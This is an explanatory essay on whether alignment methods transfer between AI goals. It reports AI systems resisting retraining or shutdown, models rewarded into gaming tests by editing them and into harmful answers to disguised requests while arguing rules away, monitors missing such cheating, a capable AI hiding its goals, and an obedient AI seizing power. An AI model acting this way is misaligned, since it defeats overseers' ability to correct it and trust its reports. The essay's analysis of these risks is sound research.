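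Training might even produce a goal that belongs to none of the characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those games. Bob would be telling the truth and Alice would never have to answer, but the system would still be deceiving the user. Similarly, an AI trained to keep hospital beds free might learn to play a cautious doctor when the wards are quiet and a brisk one when they are full. Even if both doctors cared about their patients, the AI would still be sending people home early to free up beds.

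## Cases in which a trained model was moved to other values

If the hospital buys the company's profit-seeking AI instead of building a new one, the engineers have to change what that AI pursues. Arbital's example of Gandhi and the pill suggests that an AI that truly wanted profit would have a reason to stop them.

Suppose the AI expects to earn $50 million next year if nobody changes it, and $10 million if the engineers retrain it to serve patients. It judges both futures by its present goal of earning money, so retraining looks like a loss of $40 million, however much the patients would gain. This gives the AI a reason to avoid retraining even if it has no separate wish to stay the same.

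A good AI would have the same reason to resist being changed. If it cared about patients and a new owner wanted it to maximise billing instead, it would expect patients to suffer as a result. The engineers might therefore be able to give a new AI either goal but not be able to switch an existing AI from one to the other.

Researchers have found signs that some current language models resist retraining. But developers retrain models to behave differently all the time, usually without obvious resistance.

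### Removing censorship from DeepSeek R1

Some governments set some of the values that developers must give their models. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The Chinese company DeepSeek is subject to these rules. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. Ollama's download page for *r1-1776*, a retrained version, gives an example of the original model's behavior. When a user asked how independence for Taiwan might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan instead of answering.

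The American AI company Perplexity released the retrained version, R1 1776, in February 2025. eWeek quotes its team as saying that they could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the method. Human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. The team developed a classifier to detect text about these topics in several languages and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts, discarding any that contained information about identifiable people. For each remaining prompt, they produced a factual answer with written reasoning in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned the model on the results.

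Perplexity compiled more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, in several languages, to test the model. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. In its description of the model, *R1 1776*, Perplexity calls the answers unbiased and accurate, and reports that the model did about as well as the original on several mathematics and reasoning tests.

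The company ran these tests on its own product, and they cover less than it claims. An answer can be direct and still be slanted or false, so a test for evasion can't show that a model is unbiased. The result on reasoning is more useful to the hospital because it suggests that engineers can change how a model treats a set of subjects without making it less capable.

R1's censorship was also fairly easy to remove. It affected particular topics, while the pursuit of profit would affect almost every decision the company's AI made. R1's pretraining data probably included uncensored accounts of many of these topics, so Perplexity may mostly have had to train it to give information it had already learned. And R1's evasions were probably habits of answering, so it had no reason to protect them the way Gandhi protects his values.

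People will disagree about whether this was a move to better values, and a Chinese regulator could call R1 1776 a worse model. But they can agree about the technique, because fine-tuning on written answers works the same way whoever chooses the answers. DeepSeek's own methods have been just as easy to reuse. In 2024 its researchers published Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has a model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used this algorithm to train one of OpenAI's models to favour America.

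### A few lines in Grok's instructions

Developers can also change a model's conduct without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. Elon Musk's company xAI has often done this with Grok, the chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views, as long as they were substantiated.

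On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

xAI apologised and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Late on July 7, a change to the code had accidentally added some outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI's staff experimented with the wording and blamed three passages. One told Grok that it tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

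None of these passages mentions Hitler or Jews. Matching the tone of a post does no harm in a conversation about football, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to write more of it. xAI said the instructions had made Grok ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to write an engaging reply. A hospital could make a similar mistake by telling its AI to be warm and talk the way patients talk, because the AI might then agree with a frightened patient who believes his heart pills are poison.

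PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X* points instead to the instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had deliberately added a few days earlier and which was not among the three passages it blamed. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a post he wrote a few days later, saying that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

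These explanations are compatible. Under the persona selection model, a network pretrained on millions of online arguments can imitate many trolls, and an instruction to be blunt, offensive and engaging could easily make it imitate one. If so, both the instructions and the pretraining text contributed.

Even the change that xAI wanted was uneven. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used. By July 11, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports only that Grok still leaned left on those issues. It adds that a version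 for businesses, which runs without these system prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

A hospital could change an obedient AI's goal in an afternoon, but so could anyone else with access to the AI's instructions. In May 2025, an xAI employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions without permission, and Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI removed the line. Grok's obedience also made it easy to end both this incident and the one in which it praised Hitler quickly. xAI had not trained Grok to admire Hitler, so deleting the instructions removed most of the cause.

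### Undoing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the broad misconduct that can follow training on narrow bad examples. Because it comes from training, it can't be removed by deleting instructions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored misaligned models' earlier behaviour by training them further on a few hundred benign examples. Betley and colleagues had used 6,000 flawed programs to produce the effect.

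That is very little data, and a hospital that found this kind of fault in its AI would have good reason to try the same fix. But these models had been ordinary helpful assistants before the bad training, and the good examples may have worked mainly by restoring that character. It would be more impressive if a few hundred examples could turn a model that had only ever been a ruthless trader into a devoted nurse.

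Training in good behaviour can also be easy to undo. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Baines and colleagues (2026), in which a small fraction of conflicting examples erased the effects of training a model on documents about good behaviour. Other studies they cite found more lasting effects. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when developers later trained the model to be more capable, and models trained towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than comparable models. Khursheed and colleagues suspect that good character often survives later reinforcement learning because that learning doesn't reward the opposite behaviour, so they designed their own experiment to reward it.

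### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, and wrote a constitution with five rules. The model should avoid causing harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses, such as mild cheddar, to six others, such as Stilton. They included the rules about America and cheese because the original model had no such preferences, which makes it easy to see whether training instilled them and whether they last.

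The constitution came in three versions:

- *Bare rules* states the rules and gives no reason for them.
- *Assigned rules* tells the model to follow them because its constitution assigns them.
- *Value-grounded rules* derives the other four from loyalty to America. For instance, the model should avoid harm because other countries won't adopt American AI that they can't trust.

The researchers trained one model on each version. Each model learned first from synthetic documents about its rules and then from example answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, in which another model judged whether the trained model's answers followed the constitution. After training, all three almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, and they gave reasons that matched their training. When asked why it had recommended IBM over Fujitsu, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution.

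The models were then trained against the constitution. One form of this training rewarded them for answering harmful requests worded in a certain disguised style, and penalised them for answering the same requests when worded plainly. The table shows the share of 313 new disguised requests that received a seriously harmful answer.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
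| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Trained on a constitution | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Trained on a constitution, which the judge goes on rewarding for other requests | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The constitutions slowed the models' decline but did not stop it, and the rule against harm may have had little to do with the delay. When Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on the bare rules with that rule removed, it gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests after 60 steps, compared with 55–64% for the three models trained with the rule. Something else about the training must have slowed the decline, and if the models were defending a value, it was not clearly the avoidance of harm.

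The other form of training rewarded cheating. The models worked on programming tasks that they could pass without solving, for example by editing the tests. The researchers then gave them tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with constitutions also learned to cheat, and mixing in further rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. Those rewards came from short conversations, some of them about not gaming a metric, and their effect didn't carry over to programming.

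### Whether the reasons for the rules mattered

Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the choice of constitution made little difference. Some of their figures differ a good deal, but they point in different directions:

| Measure | Original model | Bare rules | Assigned rules | Value-grounded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in simulated office work, before any training against the rules | 2.4% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 3.7% |
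| Harmful answers to disguised requests after 60 steps, when the constitution judge scored only plainly worded requests | – | 45–58% | 25–31% | 53–65% |
| Cheating on one set of programming tasks after rewards for cheating | 38% | – | 52% | 13% |
| Lying under pressure, before and after rewards for cheating | – | – | 18.6%, then 29.4% | 18.2%, then 20.0% |

The value-grounded model appears to do best in the office and at programming, and the assigned-rules model at refusing disguised requests. The researchers found that the gap between 52% and 13% was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. They planned three runs for each model but had to discard one of the assigned-rules runs because of a technical fault. The figures for lying are also hard to interpret. Training the value-grounded model to fix bugs, without deliberately rewarding cheating, raised its lying rate to 22.7%, more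 than rewarding cheating did.

The experiment trained only one model on each constitution, so it can't rule out that explaining the reasons for rules helps. Khursheed and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it did. The reason they tested was also odd, because a model that avoids harm to protect its country's exports has a rather weak motive to care about the victim. A constitution that based the same rule on concern for people might hold up better, and it would be closer to what the hospital would write.

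The first row of the table is also a warning for the hospital. In the simulated office, the bare-rules and assigned-rules models did harmful things, such as forwarding confidential documents to an outside address, more often than the original model did. This happened even though their constitutions told them to avoid harm and nobody had yet rewarded them for breaking a rule.

### Rules that a model remembers and argues away

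The models trained on constitutions could still recall their rules when they broke them. The researchers used another language model to read the reasoning written before each harmful answer. By the end of training, 92% of these passages contained an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One passage excused a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". In another, a model justified using stolen credit cards on the grounds that the crime was non-lethal.

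Putting the constitution back into a model's instructions lowered its rate of harmful answers in all 12 runs, but most of the harm remained. A hospital that rewarded its AI for freeing up beds couldn't rely on including its principles in the instructions for every task. The AI might agree with the rule about patient safety and still wrongly conclude that a patient is only slightly unwell.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such rewards may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew. They mention the break-in at Hugging Face and a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that the targets were simulated.

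Overseers can take some comfort when a model writes down its bad arguments, because a monitor can look for them. But on one set of programming tasks, monitoring models caught a smaller share of the cheating by the models with constitutions than of the cheating by the original model, mostly because the models cheated on different tasks. On the 70 tasks where all of them cheated, the monitors did about equally well.

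Parts of the trained character also survived. On short written tasks, which were unlike the programming tasks, the models with constitutions still cheated about half as often as the original, even after being rewarded for cheating. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly lasted, but loyalty to America often faded, even when the further training didn't oppose it. In runs that rewarded only harmless answers, the models still chose the listed cheese at least 90% of the time, while their preference for American companies ended between 19% and 89%. If the taste in cheese had depended on patriotism, it should have weakened too, so this result counts against the idea that a model can hold its rules together by deriving them from one central value.

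### From good to bad and from bad to good

None of these models kept the conduct that its trainers set out to replace. This is only weak evidence against the argument from Gandhi's pill. A small model that handles one request after another may not detect that anyone is changing it, and a model with no lasting goals has no reason to resist the change. The company's AI plans investments years ahead, so it would be a better test of the argument than any of these models.

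Khursheed and colleagues give fairly direct evidence that training can move a model from good conduct to bad, because their models learned to avoid harm and then to cause it. However, they worked with a single small model and rewarded harmful answers far more openly than a developer would by accident. The evidence that training can move a model from bad conduct to good is less direct. Wang and colleagues restored their models' earlier character, and Perplexity removed restrictions from a model that probably already knew the answers. The hospital's engineers might have no earlier, kinder character to restore, particularly if the company had put the pursuit of profit into the pretraining text.

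The amounts of training also don't show whether it is easier to move a model toward good values or toward harmful ones. Wang and colleagues needed a few hundred good examples, while 120 steps of rewards for harmful answers used more than 100,000 scored answers. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a written example gives the model the exact answer to learn, while a score only rates an answer it produced. A fair comparison would train similar models in both directions with the same method, starting from equally well-established characters.

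The behavior of the models with constitutions suggests that the hospital should also expect a converted AI to keep some of its old conduct. Those models became harmful when requests were written in one style but still refused plain requests, so anyone who tested them only with plain requests would have thought them safe. An AI trader retrained as a nurse could have the opposite fault. It might be gentle in every conversation the engineers included, but still bargain like a trader when a patient's family asks what another week of care would cost.

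## What an error costs under different targets

A method can be equally reliable at aligning an AI to profit and to patients' welfare and still be too dangerous for the hospital, because its mistakes there do more harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the method has a 10% chance of producing a near miss, an AI whose goal is close to the intended one but differs in a way that matters. The company's AI might learn to value revenue instead of profit, and do 5 units of harm before anyone stops it. The hospital's AI might learn to value survival but not comfort, and do 1,000 units of harm by keeping dying patients alive in pain.

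| Target | Chance of a near miss | Cost of a near miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Patients' welfare | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

The engineers hit both targets equally often, but the expected loss is 200 times as large for the hospital. To bring the hospital's expected loss down to the company's 0.5, they would have to reduce the chance of a near miss to 1 in 2,000. The hospital might instead accept the risk if success did enough good. With a 90% chance of success, its AI would have to do at least 111 units of good when it worked to make up for the near misses, compared with 0.56 for the company's.

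These numbers put money and pain on one scale, and people would disagree about how to do that. Errors also don't always do more damage when the target is benign. An error by a profit-seeking AI that ran a national power grid could do far more damage than an error by a kind one that booked physiotherapy. The damage depends on how much power the AI has, how soon people can undo its mistakes, and whether its goal involves beings who can suffer.

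### Why almost caring can be worse than not caring

An AI that valued only diamonds might let a patient die, but it would not aim to prolong her pain. The AI that values survival but not comfort might keep her alive in pain for years, leaving her worse off even though its values are closer to what the hospital asked for.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that a superintelligence asked to fill the universe with happy creatures might create vast numbers of minds with severe depression or schizophrenia if its idea of a happy mind were slightly wrong. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips would probably kill everyone, but it would have less reason to create minds like these. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) calls risks of severe suffering on an astronomical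 scale "s-risks".

This implies that better aim could at first make things worse. The earlier toy calculation, which treated goals as points on a line with σ as the typical error, can show how. The hospital still needs an AI within 1 unit of the intended goal. Suppose an AI between 1 and 3 units away is a near miss, and one more than 3 units away doesn't care about people at all.

| Typical error (σ) | Success | Near miss | Wide miss |
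|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.01% | almost never |

When the engineers reduce σ from 100 to 1, near misses become about 20 times as common, but they almost disappear when σ falls to 0.25. Tomasik compares this pattern to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no income tax at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. More alignment research could raise or lower the risk of a near miss, depending on which side of the peak people are on, and nobody knows which side that is.

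Tomasik himself doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI that cared about people in a slightly wrong way might still refuse to create the worst agony. One that wanted paperclips would have no such scruples and might run painful simulations of people or animals if it found them useful. He has no firm opinion on which would cause more suffering.

### Reversing the sign

The most extreme near miss is an AI that understands human values perfectly and works against them. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Arbital, last edited in 2017), Yudkowsky points out that an AI that maximises people's true values, V, is very similar in design to one that maximises −V. He calls an outcome "hyperexistential" if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

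Suppose someone reversed the sign of the goal given to the AI that scheduled the operating theatre. If the goal were profit, the AI would keep the theatre free, which happens to be the best choice for patients, and lose an expected $1,100. If the goal were healthy years, it would book the cosmetic operation and add 0.1 expected healthy years instead of 3. Neither mistake is a disaster, because the AI had only three options. With more options, an AI with the reversed profit goal might give away the company's buildings, and one with the reversed health goal might poison the water supply.

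The harm also depends on how much worse things could get. The world contains few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so an AI that destroyed them all would do little damage. A reversal could do much more damage if the AI's goal were to prevent suffering. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. Preventing all of it would remove 1 unit of suffering, while a reversed AI could add almost a million. By this calculation, giving an AI the goal of preventing suffering would do more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful.

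People do make such mistakes. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign aide described a fraudulent email as "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into her campaign chairman's account. Tomasik observes that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a sign error in AI training. Researchers at OpenAI were using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone, with a separate penalty that kept its writing close to ordinary English. Then a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have made the model produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model wrote fluent English that raters would hate. The researchers had told raters to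 give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

The rest of the method worked as intended. The raters had clear instructions about which outputs were worst, and the model learned from the raters to produce exactly those. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to write vivid physical descriptions. If the bug had reversed only that target, the result might have been nothing worse than vague prose.

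Bad data can have a similar effect without any bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model on 1,000 harmful comparisons from one subject reversed its preferences in seven other subjects. The same data changed the language model that the reward model was built from less completely. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues call reversed comparisons "ubiquitous" in human feedback. Their training algorithm allows for this by estimating how likely each comparison is to be reversed. That should help with scattered mistakes, but not with a bug that reverses the reward after the model has learned it.

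### Whether anyone would catch the error

The simplest reply is that a reversed AI would be easy to notice. Anyone who had read a few lines of the GPT-2 model's output would have stopped the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt the assembly line. Tomasik adds that developers could use error-correcting memory and have independent teams each specify the goal. Yudkowsky notes that a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is also close in design to one that gives −34, and engineers prevent the error.

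These safeguards are convincing for an AI that people can watch and switch off, but weaker for one capable enough to hide what it wants. Such an AI would understand that its developers had made a mistake and have no reason to help them correct it.

Another reply is that developers can't yet aim well enough for this to matter. If Yudkowsky is right about how crude current methods are, most failures will be wide misses, which could still kill everyone. Language models trained on examples also have no single number for V whose sign a bug could flip. But emergent misalignment shows that a small error can produce a character much worse than an indifferent one.

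Yudkowsky wants developers to keep their distance from hyperexistential outcomes anyway, because they are so bad and because they are narrow targets that should be easy to avoid. One idea is to add a decoy to the AI's goal, such as a rule that the worst thing in the world is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the goal's sign were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with these papers instead of torturing people. He thinks this would fail, because the AI would notice that nobody would ever make such a paper if not for this odd rule, and would leave the rule out of its successors. A better decoy would be some harmless event that happens now and then anyway, which the AI would make a small effort to prevent.

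His preferred solution is to keep a full description of human values out of early AIs, especially any description of what people consider worse than death. If people label examples for the AI, they should give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". A reversed AI might then kill people, but its goal would not distinguish worse outcomes from death.

This conflicts with Armstrong's argument that an AI needs to understand human values to avoid harming people. A hospital's AI has to know that some patients would rather die than live in constant pain, or it will make the mistake in the opening example. Language models' training data also already includes a great deal about cruelty. Developers can still keep that knowledge out of the AI's goal, but Yudkowsky's advice suits an AI with one narrow technical task much better than an AI nurse.

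### Checking the target before anyone can hit it

Getting better at aligning an AI to a target can't help if the target is wrong. Thomas Cederborg argues that researchers should look for flaws in targets now, before anyone can build an AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi describe this work as asking what would happen if someone successfully aligned an AI to a proposed target. They focus on a "Sovereign AI", a powerful AI that no person or group controls.

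Their main example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates for everyone alive negotiate in an imaginary parliament. Under the proposed rules, people who want to hurt others have an advantage in the negotiation. This advantage grows with the amount of harm they want to do, and is largest for a group that wants everyone else to suffer as much as possible. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, Cederborg writes that nobody noticed this for more than a decade.

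The flaw was harmless in the parliament's original use, which Bostrom proposed as a way for one person to weigh several moral theories. Hardly anyone believes a theory that says it is good to make things worse by the standards of other theories. But among billions of people, some do want to hurt others. Majority rule can also become more dangerous when an AI carries it out. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer the other 49% to suffer. In ordinary politics, oppressing so many people would be difficult and risky for the majority. An AI that always chose the option that beat every other option in a vote would make the 49% suffer.

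Cederborg and Chi argue that this work shouldn't wait until AIs can help with it, because an assistant that helps people achieve "what we want" already needs a definition of "we", including a way to settle disagreements. Developers would have made some of the most important choices before the analysis began. There may also be little time. In one of their scenarios, an AI that obeys the world's voters has shut down all rival projects, and a two-thirds majority can launch a Sovereign AI. The majority is losing supporters, so it has a reason to act before anyone has checked its plan properly. Critics could still stop the launch by finding one fatal flaw, even without a better target to offer.

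The opposing view is that aiming should come first. If Soares is right that most of the problem is aiming an AI at anything at all, a perfect target is useless to people who can't aim an AI at it. Cederborg accepts that even a complete theory of targets would not stop a misaligned AI from causing extinction. One commenter on the essay would rather build AIs that accept correction, and doubts that governments or armies would ever hand over power irreversibly. Another finds it hard to see how the analysis applies to current AI systems.

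A third commenter mentioned the research group Orthogonal, which is trying to write a version of coherent extrapolated volition in mathematics. That version would cover only one person or a small group, but its members could be people who want everyone's values satisfied. Cederborg replied that if the group succeeded, its methods could probably be used to hit almost any target. This would make it much easier to align an AI to a better set of values, but it would also make a mistake in choosing the target more dangerous.

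Analyzing alignment targets for flaws becomes more urgent as developers get better at hitting the target they choose. If they have a 1% chance of hitting it, a terrible target will do its particular kind of harm at most 1% of the time. At 90%, the target becomes the main danger. Finding flaws needs only a few people, so there is a good case for starting before aiming becomes that reliable. Seth Herd, who gives priority to aiming, agrees in a comment on *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) that somebody has to do this work.

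### Targets that tolerate mistakes

Developers could also choose a target that makes their mistakes easier to correct. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd proposes that the AI's central goal should be to follow instructions from the people in charge. Like a good employee, it should interpret those instructions as they were meant and check before doing anything important. If the hospital told such an AI to shorten the waiting list, it would ask before cancelling everyone's follow-up appointments.

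Instruction-following overlaps with corrigibility, since an AI with this target should stop when someone tells it to. Developers also don't have to settle what is good for people before they start. They can ask the AI how it would interpret different orders, tell it to be honest about its motives, and retrain it if they don't like the answers.

In the opening example, a near miss at the hospital caused a loss of 1,000 units. If the people in charge caught 99 out of 100 near misses before any harm occurred, the expected loss would fall from 100 units to 1, even though the method would be no more accurate.

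Herd thinks that an imperfect AI of this kind would improve over time, because it would help people find its faults. He calls this a "broad basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Suppose each round of correction halves the AI's error, as long as the error is below 10 units. An AI that starts 8 units from the target will be 4 away after one round, then 2, then 1. If it starts 12 units away, it may lie about its motives, and the corrections will not work. Whether an imperfect AI can be corrected this way therefore depends on how wide the basin is, which nobody has measured.

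*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* makes a similar argument for AIs that try to learn human values, and lists three conditions:

- The AI has to be willing to change its own goals. It cannot use its present goals to judge the change, because they will always oppose it.
- It has to care about what people want, and not merely know that they would like it to be aligned.
- The changes have to bring it closer to human values overall without taking it out of the basin, which would be a large and difficult research project.

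The first condition rules out an AI that reasons as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. The essay proposes to meet this condition by trying to persuade the AI that anything people build gets its purpose from them. A profit-seeking AI could agree that its makers intended something else and still seek profit. The argument can help only with an AI that already cares about its makers' intentions, as the second condition states.

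An obedient AI can also go wrong. Herd warns that it might kill its owner after the first order so that nobody could interrupt it, or seize power to ensure it could carry out every future order. An AI whose goal is to obey future orders also has a reason to avoid being shut down. He thinks people could solve these problems if AI improved slowly over months or years, but that a sudden jump in ability might make his plan unworkable. Replacing part of the system with a more powerful model could also give the system new ways to deceive.

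The Hugging Face break-in showed that obedience isn't easy to instil either. Herd believes his target improves the odds, but he still thinks pausing development would be wiser.

### Who gives the instructions

An obedient AI would make transfer easy, because the hospital could change the AI's goal by changing its instructions. But anyone else who controlled the AI could do the same, as with Grok. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* claims that any method able to point an AI at the flourishing of all could point it at anything, citing the orthogonality thesis. That thesis is only about which agents could exist, not about what a given method can produce, but the claim is nearly true of an AI designed to obey.

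Matthew Barnett, who argued that language models have made values easier to specify, predicts that most owners will use obedient AIs for their own benefit. A typical American household in 2019 spent only 3.1% of its money on gifts and charity. People today are far richer than their ancestors but still spend mostly on themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett expects aligned AI to affect people much as a large increase in wealth would. In his view, few people would buy an AI that worked for all of humanity, just as few would hire an employee who did.

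This is a prediction about what people will do. Even if the company's method would transfer perfectly to a benign target, people might not pay to use it that way. A critic replied that once everybody is very rich, their selfish wishes may be easy to satisfy, leaving most resources for moral aims. Barnett doubts that such wishes have a limit.

Barnett accepts that selfish use of AI isn't always harmful. Patients want to get well, so a hospital can earn money with an AI that looks after them. His argument is more worrying for those who can't pay. Most people eat meat although many dislike the suffering it causes, and he thinks people might also tolerate suffering in AIs if it made the AIs more productive. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make such faults permanent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing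 s-risks* concludes that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent vast suffering.

Some owners will be worse than selfish. Herd notes that vicious people seem to have been unusually common among leaders, and fears they would fight to control an obedient AI. A more reliable alignment method would help a tyrant as much as a hospital, because the AI would make fewer mistakes in carrying out either one's orders. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people, whether or not it escapes their control, and that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Herd hopes that the people in charge will become wiser by asking their AIs for advice. That seems more likely for a careless leader than for a cruel one, who could ask the same AI how to stay in power.

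Developers could train the AI to refuse some orders whoever gives them. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", and a reasonable assistant would not help its owner to poison someone. But every refusal is part of a value system, which the developers have to choose well and instil correctly. If they taught the hospital's AI never to let a patient die, it would protect patients from a murderous director, but it might also refuse when doctors told it to stop treating a woman who had asked to die at home.
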